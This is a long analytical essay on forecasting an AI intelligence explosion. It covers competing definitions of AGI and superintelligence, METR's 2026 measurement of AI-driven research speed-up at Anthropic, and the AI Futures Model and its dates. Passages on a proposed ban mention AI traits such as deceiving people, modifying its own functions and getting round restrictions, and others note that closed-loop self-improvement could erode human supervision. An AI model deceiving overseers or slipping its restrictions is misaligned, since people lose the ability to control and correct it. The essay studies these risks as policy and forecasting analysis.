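Some of these limits would take much longer to raise than others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will automate software research first, where the longest delay is training a new model. Chip production will probably come last, because it requires new factories. An explosion in software could therefore stall for lack of chips and resume years later.

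Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing more of them together makes chips harder to power and cool. These are good reasons to expect growth to end, but they don't show that it will end near the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence at a tiny fraction of a data centre's power. Chalmers thought the brain was unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. Data may limit growth sooner. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

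Some critics go further and claim that the loop never starts. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (November 2025) wrote that sixty years after Good there was still no example of sustained self-improvement, and that people had originated every major advance in AI model design. As evidence of diminishing returns, he noted that annual spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

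A year later, El Louadi's position can be defended only for complete self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor with no human help. Anthropic agrees that this hasn't happened and calls it "not inevitable". But the partial loop has started, with AI doing some of the research and people doing the rest.

Forecasters need to distinguish between these two kinds of scepticism. If the loop never became strong enough to matter, they could keep extending trends from the years when people did the research. If it runs for a while and then stops, those trends will mislead them, even though the sceptics are right that growth can't continue forever. Under strong feedback, the height of the ceiling greatly affects what AI can eventually do but hardly changes the date when growth stops, just as making a goal harder or easier hardly changes the date when AI reaches it.

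### Is there a fair comparison?

Electricity is a fair comparison for the spread of AI through the economy, since hospitals and factories have to reorganise around AI much as they did around electric motors. The comparison is little help in understanding AI research, because electric motors didn't design better motors. Comparisons with drugs and crops have the same weakness.

Moore's law comes closer to such a loop, because engineers design chips on computers. It shows that an industry can sustain exponential progress for decades while its research gets much harder, and that physical limits eventually matter. But people supplied nearly all the ideas, so the feedback was weak.

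World population had the strong feedback that those technologies lacked. Thorstad fairly uses it as a warning against projecting rapid growth forward. But growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, rather than because the world ran out of food or ideas. Chalmers thought the most serious obstacles to an intelligence explosion were of this sort, where systems could build better successors but don't. An AI company could similarly weaken its loop by using its chips to serve customers instead of to do research, and a government could break the loop by forbidding the research.

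## Where would the finish line be?

A government that wants to ban some kind of AI has to define it, and so does a forecaster who wants to predict when it will arrive. The engineers of the footbridge didn't have this problem. With AI, people disagree about what the goal is and how to measure the distance to it, and development might continue after the goal is reached.

### The candidates

The best-known candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* collects several others. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak,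 requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which is probably an easier goal to reach.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", instead of a single finish line. They rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" because it was at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. But they didn't specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must manage to count as general.

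OpenAI may already have reached one possible finish line, artificial general intelligence (AGI). When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's work did not end with that release. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that the company was already aiming for a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

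The same article gives an earlier target, an AI research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI has since reported that it has one. So a company can set a dated milestone for AI and reach it roughly on time, which fits the project model, though it helps that OpenAI also decides what counts as an intern.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses narrower milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

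That definition compares two whole teams, so it doesn't require AI to be better at every part of research. Enough fast copies could make up for somewhat worse judgement. The milestone depends on chips as well as the model, so a company with a large data centre might reach it using a model that would fall short at a company with fewer chips.

The group's Top-Expert-Dominating AI is broader. Lifland and colleagues describe it both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. These descriptions are not quite the same, since an AI that did every office job as well as a typical employee would meet only the first.

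Superintelligence is the furthest of these lines, at least on most definitions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) uses the word for AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Chalmers required a much larger gap between AI and humans. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses a much weaker definition. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system that only equals people could qualify, and most other writers would call that AGI.

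| Line | What reaching it would show | What would go on changing |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, in OpenAI's sense | AI can outperform people at most paid work | Its cost, how widely people use it and the work it still can't do |
| Automated Coder | An AI company no longer needs people to write code | How well AI chooses and interprets experiments |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would give up its human researchers before its AI | The speed of research and AI's skill in other fields |
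| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI can outdo the best specialists | The size of AI's lead over people |
| Superintelligence, in Scher's sense | No cognitive task remains at which people are better | AI's abilities, up to whatever the physical limits are |

Reaching one of these milestones would not make anyone stop improving AI. At the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, for example, the company would have just gained AI that is more productive than any of its human researchers, and it could use that AI to continue the work.

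### What does "80% of the way there" mean?

Suppose a chess program starts with an Elo rating of 1,000 and its programmers want it to reach 3,000. It gains 50 points a year, so after 32 years it is rated 2,600 and is 80% of the way there.

We can also measure the same program by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten, so the full distance is a 100,000-fold improvement. After 32 years the odds have improved 10,000-fold, which is only 10% of the way.

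A project manager who divides 32 years by 80% will expect the work to take 40 years in total, while one who divides by 10% will expect 320. If the program keeps gaining 50 points a year, 40 is correct. The manager could also get 40 from the odds by noticing that they grow tenfold every eight years and have one more tenfold rise to go. A percentage by itself is therefore almost useless for predicting a date, because dividing by it works only on a scale where progress is steady. This is why Robin Hanson's question about the share of the distance covered produced such varied answers.

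A forecaster can always find a scale on which past progress was steady by stretching or squeezing the units until the curve is straight. But that doesn't mean future progress will be steady on the same scale. If AI takes over more of the research, a scale fitted to the years of human research may stop working in the period the forecaster wants to predict.

Some scales also have no endpoint. Suppose an AI fails at 10% of a fixed set of tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year.

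| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | no limit |

The middle column is a straight line that stops at 100%. The last column is 100/(10 − t), the same shape as the curve with a vertical asymptote at year 10. Both columns describe the same ordinary process, in which an AI slowly stops making mistakes on a list of tasks that never gets harder. At year 9 the AI has eliminated 90% of its failures, but its progress toward infinity can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage.

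METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes successfully half the time, could have this problem too. If an AI succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length, its time horizon would be infinite, even though it would still fail at 40% of them.

The choice of unit also affects claims about how much AI has already sped up research. Cotra calculates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR's estimate suggests, the company must be finding better methods perhaps two to three times as fast, and its researchers must be working maybe ten times as fast as before. The last figure is so high partly because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up. If the company had aimed for a tenfold acceleration, it could say that it had reached its goal or that it was still far from it, depending on which of these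 it measured.

There may be no single scale for measuring progress, since Tadepalli finds that capability and efficiency can't replace each other. If one model can do 95% of research tasks but costs more than a person, and another can do 70% of them for almost nothing, it isn't clear which is closer to replacing a company's researchers.

Forecasters can use several measures at once. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate AI's skill at choosing experiments, the speed-up that staff report, the share of research work at each level of automation, and the relation between research speed and scores on a general capability index. These simple extrapolations place the same milestone at dates up to about a year apart. That is good agreement by the standards of AI forecasting, but it doesn't settle which measure to trust.

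### Is AGI a milestone?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think the search for the right line is mostly a mistake. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded, and because the bomb had immediate effects on the war and on world politics. They argue that AGI will have neither property.

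They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- **Definitions based on impact**, such as OpenAI's, describe the world as much as the AI. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so nobody can test for AGI in a laboratory.
- **Definitions based on how the AI works inside**, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, are very hard to check. AI may also transform society well before it thinks as people do.
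- **Definitions based on test scores** encourage companies to build AI that does well on the tests and may not be useful for anything else.

They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would be no reason for anyone to act differently, because businesses would still need years to reorganise around AI and rival countries would soon have similar models. In their view, the danger would depend more on how much power people gave AI than on what it could do, since a very capable system can remain a tool under supervision.

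Brockman's remark about Astra supports the first half of this argument. OpenAI's president said the model "could" qualify as AGI, a hedge he would not have needed if AGI were as observable as a nuclear explosion. The second half is less secure, because although Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people can choose to keep a very capable AI under supervision, greater capability can make supervision harder.

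They make an exception for recursive self-improvement, which might speed up AI research enormously and cause sudden changes. They accept that they could be wrong about it and want early warning systems for it. But they think AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, because either AGI or recursive self-improvement could arrive long before the other.

### Who wins the AI race?

The idea of a finish line has more influence in politics than in forecasting. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. His administration's AI Action Plan compares the competition with China to the space race.

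Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race had a clear end, when astronauts put a flag on the Moon, and that AI has nothing similar. They argue that countries will keep accumulating capabilities, and that a lead will be brief because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

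On their account, a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening the rival with annihilation. They think anyone who means this by "winning" should say so openly.

Leads do last in some technologies. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, where success depends on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They think AI is different because its ideas spread through published papers, public access to models and staff who change employers. Their argument is more convincing for algorithms than for the chips that run them.

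They are less convincing on recursive self-improvement. They argue that a lasting advantage would require exponential growth, that diminishing returns make such growth doubtful, and that competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. But even exponential growth wouldn't widen the lead in relative terms. If two countries both double their AI capability every year and one is six months ahead, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as the other.

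Under super-exponential growth, by contrast, a constant delay produces a growing ratio between the leader's capability and its rival's. Suppose again that one country is six months ahead, but that capability follows the feedback curve 16/(4 − t)², which has its asymptote at year 4. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival after one year, 4 times after three and a half years, and 36 times after 3.9 years.

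This still doesn't create a finish line. Once the leader reaches some limit, the rival reaches it six months later and they are level again. The leader gets a large but temporary advantage, and whether it "wins" depends on whether it uses that advantage to do something irreversible. An intelligence explosion would therefore make Arbel and Tokson's question about what winning means more urgent.

### Lines that change the pace

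Some AI milestones may matter because they speed up later progress, even if they aren't the finish line. Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI as good as the best human researchers to lead soon afterwards to AI that matches the best experts in every field. On this view, the Superhuman AI Researcher is worth forecasting because growth rates measured before it may not apply after it.

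Narayanan disagrees. Commenting on Anthropic's figures for AI's share of its research, he predicts that even complete automation of research tasks "won't be a phase change". His evidence is that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still employ engineers. He expects AI to do whatever people can specify as a task, while people do the hard-to-specify work between tasks and so continue to set the pace.

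The software companies are a fair precedent for AI taking over one part of a job, but weaker evidence about what happens when it takes over the rest. Even if, as Narayanan expects, there is no sudden jump at any particular percentage, the last few percentage points could matter more than all the earlier ones, because the part left to people limits the speed-up.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people will keep some essential part of the work. Narayanan hopes they will, because their involvement also gives them chances to supervise. Although he is a leading critic of milestones, he sees a real danger in a closed loop, where AI improves AI without people, and considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of compute used in training.

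### Lines that trigger a decision

A town beside a river may plan to evacuate when the water reaches five metres. Nothing special happens to the river at that height, and it may keep rising. The town still needs to choose a height in advance, because people who start arguing about the danger during a flood will probably leave too late.

AI companies and governments need lines for the same reason. Such a line must be measurable and low enough to leave time to act, and people must agree in advance what to do when it is crossed. It doesn't have to mark an endpoint or a natural boundary.

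Anthropic has a line of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. As Cotra explains, the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" by AI when two conditions hold. Its models must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than more compute or other resources.

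It has proved hard to tell whether this line has been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company put its central estimate at just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

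METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. METR still agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, which is consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. By early November Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it had already done so.

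Part of the difficulty is that the speed-up cannot be measured precisely enough to distinguish 1.97-fold from twofold. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold.

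Whether Anthropic has crossed the line also depends on how the line is worded. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic is therefore still below the line if AI has to double the pace by itself, but has probably crossed it if the pace has to double with AI as the main cause.

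Anthropic also chooses where to put the line. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among recent policy changes. Updating a threshold can be reasonable, since people learn more about what to measure. But a town would worry if the company that owned the dam could move the mark on the river gauge, take the reading and black out most of the record.

This is the main argument for legal lines. When they announced their bill, Sanders and Casar complained that AI companies had not backed up their own commitments to pause (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Casar has also said that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

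Their bill, which Congress has not passed, would ban superintelligence and any AI with even one of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) adds the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers, and "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The ban would cover developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

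Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would already outlaw the leading models. It's debatable what counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and whether AI that does a quarter of the work automates it, but the objection is mostly right. A line that current models have already crossed can't give early warning, though it could still work as a ban, which may be what the sponsors want.

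A definition that suits one purpose may also fail at another. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit every definition of AGI. A law that applied only to Scher's kind of superintelligence might take effect only after AI had surpassed people at everything. A law based on the Sanders and Casar definition would take effect much earlier, but it would also cover many systems that pose no such threat. Lawmakers have to decide which error is worse, but forecasters have no comparable reason to prefer one definition.

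The bill does contain one finish line. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Officials could check whether that had happened, and development would then resume.

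## How is it forecast now, and what did 2026 do to the models?

The AI Futures Project has built the feedback loop into a detailed public model, and the first good measurements to compare it with came in 2026. By November, AI seemed to be speeding up research at Anthropic more than nearly all of the group's simulations had predicted.

### The AI Futures Model

The model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the automation of all coding. It runs in a loop:

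1. The compute in a training run, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, gives "effective compute", the model's measure of capability. Chip supply follows a projection from outside, but the loop itself determines the software's efficiency.
2. More effective compute lets AI do more coding tasks. It also gives AI better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments that turn out to be worth running.
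3. People, AI agents and chips together determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort, R.
5. Research effort improves software efficiency, S, according to dS/dt = S¹⁻ᵝR. This is the equation that Charles Jones used for technological progress, with β for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Better software then raises effective compute, and the loop begins again.

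Suppose AI doubles a company's coding labour while its stock of chips stays the same. If coding and chips matter equally, the company can run about 41% more experiments. If better research taste also makes each experiment 10% more valuable, research effort rises by about 56%.

Taste improves slowly at first because AI replaces only the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. If five researchers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for taste, their average is 3. An AI that scores 2 replaces only the weakest and raises the average to 3.2. An AI that scores 4 raises it to 4.2, and one that scores 6 replaces everybody and raises it to 6. Each extra point of AI taste raises the average by more than the last, until AI makes all the choices.

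An August 2026 update added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. This training time is part of what Toby Ord calls the generation time, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### How good does an Automated Coder have to be?

To give a date, the model also needs an estimate of how capable AI must be to replace a company's coding staff. This estimate was first based on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what task length would mark the full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would.

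Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the best public models had reached a horizon of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, AI would need about nine months to reach tasks that take a person a working month, 22 months to reach those that take a working year and 34 months to reach those that take ten working years. The choice of target therefore moves the date by about two years even if the trend holds exactly. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will steepen.

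So in August the authors added two other methods. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the earliest dates, estimated that the current uplift is 2, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date around May 2028. If the current uplift were already 4, which was the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, it would take only 13 months.

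Measuring how much AI speeds up programmers has become harder as AI has become more useful. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second trial gave unreliable results. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of the tasks without AI, and their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Some participants ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task had taken.

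Surveys probably err in the other direction. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. After allowing for one unusually strong model, the AI Futures Project calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for uplift minus 1. Continuing that trend from April gives an uplift of 13 in November, and Cotra reports that staff informally estimate about 12. The reported uplift has followed a steady trend, but it would also do so if staff consistently exaggerated.

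The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The method extends this relationship and relies on a guess about how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on the share of its compute that a company uses to serve customers and its profit on each sale.

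All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all of them himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the human time. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works. AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

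An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, and someone who already knows a project can often do a newcomer's two-hour task in far less time.

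METR compared several curves in March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the family of curves that includes 1/(10 − t). This is evidence against an approaching asymptote in the data up to then, but weaker evidence about later years, because AI did little of the research that produced the models in that data.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months that would move a forecast by only about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

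A bigger problem is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work. At an 80% success rate, the trend-based time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

If real work stayed 33 times behind METR's trend, it would reach any given horizon about 18 months later than the trend implies. That delay would matter a good deal for dates in 2027 but much less for the general picture. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would be more serious because the trend for real work would then be slower as well as behind. The gap may be widening partly because staff give AI harder tasks as it improves, whereas METR's tasks stay the same between updates.

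The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, partly to find out how far progress in coding carries over to work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such weaknesses matter for AI research because the choice of a research direction is also hard to check quickly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

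Time horizons measure what models can do, but not how much they speed up research. METR tried to measure that directly between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

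Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The AI Futures Model treats equal steps on the ECI as equal multiples of effective compute, so if Anthropic's effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, it would now grow about 80-fold a year.

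The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, METR suggested, Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores are probably the better guide.

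METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but this applies only to the current pace, because other causes had probably been important in late 2025. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

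Anthropic's speed-up may instead come from reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use to teach models to reason at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in pace when it introduced such models in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to help from AI, because agents weren't good enough then, so Anthropic's may simply be the same gain arriving later. This would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes developers that had already sped up.

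If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace, but if AI is the main cause and keeps improving, the pace should rise further. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The redacted evidence might be, and METR had seen both that evidence and the public scores when it guessed 80%.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including more of Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one can still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its usual pace.

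### Extrapolating Anthropic's automation

Anthropic's figures for automation look more dramatic than METR's estimate but are harder to interpret. The share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August, according to ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic says its other well-known figure, an eightfold rise in code per person, is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

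If we take the February share to be exactly 1%, three simple curves through the two points give very different dates.

| Curve | When Claude would lead 95% of the research |
|---|---|
| Exponential | October 2026 |
| S-curve | March 2027 |
| Straight line | January 2028 |

The exponential curve has already failed, and it was never a sensible choice for a share that can't exceed 100%. The other two curves are both plausible but give dates ten months apart. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from more of Anthropic's data. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

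Such dates depend on the assumption that the work Claude leads now is representative of the work that remains. If Claude took over the easiest research first, the last few per cent could take much longer than any of these curves imply.

### A four per cent event

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later before moving it earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before coding was fully automated.

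Their forecasts moved slightly earlier between April and August 2026. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. The model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was 70%, but his co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered the figure to 60%.

METR published its assessment less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, to which the model had given less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's inputs. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right, the group's mistake was in the assumption it had made more cautious in December.

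Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, and the model may have been less wrong than this suggests. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range.

One of two revisions to the forecast kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Among these, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the dates later, because the speed-up in the remaining futures had been growing more slowly.

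Filtering makes the model match the latest measurement without correcting whatever made that measurement so unlikely in the model. In the typical future that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September. That could be true, or it might be an unrealistic assumption required to reach 1.7.

The authors' other approach was to extend recent trends without the full model.

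| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Assumes no further speed-up from automation |
| Speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate, though growth may also be faster than exponential |
| Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 | Assumes no further speed-up from automation |
| Research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
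| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that software progress alone can cause an explosion |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | Relies on futures that the model had considered very unlikely |

The top three methods resemble project forecasts because they extend a recent rate towards a fixed target. Two of them give dates within a year of the full feedback model's. When a milestone is only about a year away, the feedback loop has little time to change the date, so measuring the current pace well matters more. But these methods do well partly because the recent data already include the acceleration, which a forecaster extending the pace of 2024 would have missed.

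The full model also forecasts what follows the milestone, which a straight line fitted to earlier research can't do. All the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so a long pause would not show they were wrong.

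### Does a faster pace make an explosion more likely?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson divides the loop into three links and assesses what the findings imply for each.

Davidson now thinks the first link, from better AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he previously thought. A moderate improvement in models seems to have brought a large increase in useful work. Cotra compares the effect to a time warp that gives each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten working for one day would get less done than one researcher with ten days, because its members have to coordinate.

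The second link is from more labour to more total research effort. Progress had roughly doubled even though the growth of compute hadn't sped up. That rules out the strictest view, that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips, but compute could still become a bottleneck later.

The last link runs from research effort back to better AI. Davidson thinks it is slightly stronger than he expected, because new training methods such as reinforcement learning made progress easier. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this link more, since something must explain the faster progress. But if a single discovery caused the acceleration, it may not happen again.

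Davidson's evidence for the first two links depends heavily on METR being right about the cause. If Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from learning to train reasoning models, it is weak evidence of how well AI labour can make up for scarce chips. Another difficulty, raised by Cotra, is that AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Davidson is still unsure whether an explosion will happen. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks would be more than people could handle.

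### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. The scenario gives dates and numbers, so it can be compared with what actually happens.

In August 2026 they judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. The scenario correctly predicted that coding would be the first part of AI research to change substantially. Its largest quantitative error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. It also predicted that China would combine its AI projects, which had not happened as far as they could tell, but it was about right on how far behind the best Chinese models would be.

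Kokotajlo adjusted his forecast using a speed of about 75% of the scenario's, so an event the scenario places 12 months ahead would take 16 months. He therefore put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, or early 2028 if the true speed was nearer 60%. The footbridge's manager would revise a schedule the same way after finding that the steel workshop was working at three-quarters of the expected rate. This method works if everything is running slower than the scenario by the same constant factor, but not if the feedback is weaker or stronger than in the scenario.

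By November the comparison looked different. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven acceleration in METR's assessment was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution to research can be ahead of the scenario even when progress on average is behind it, and that contribution has the most influence on what happens next.

### What does a six-week delay cost?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and make its AI behave as intended. Smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

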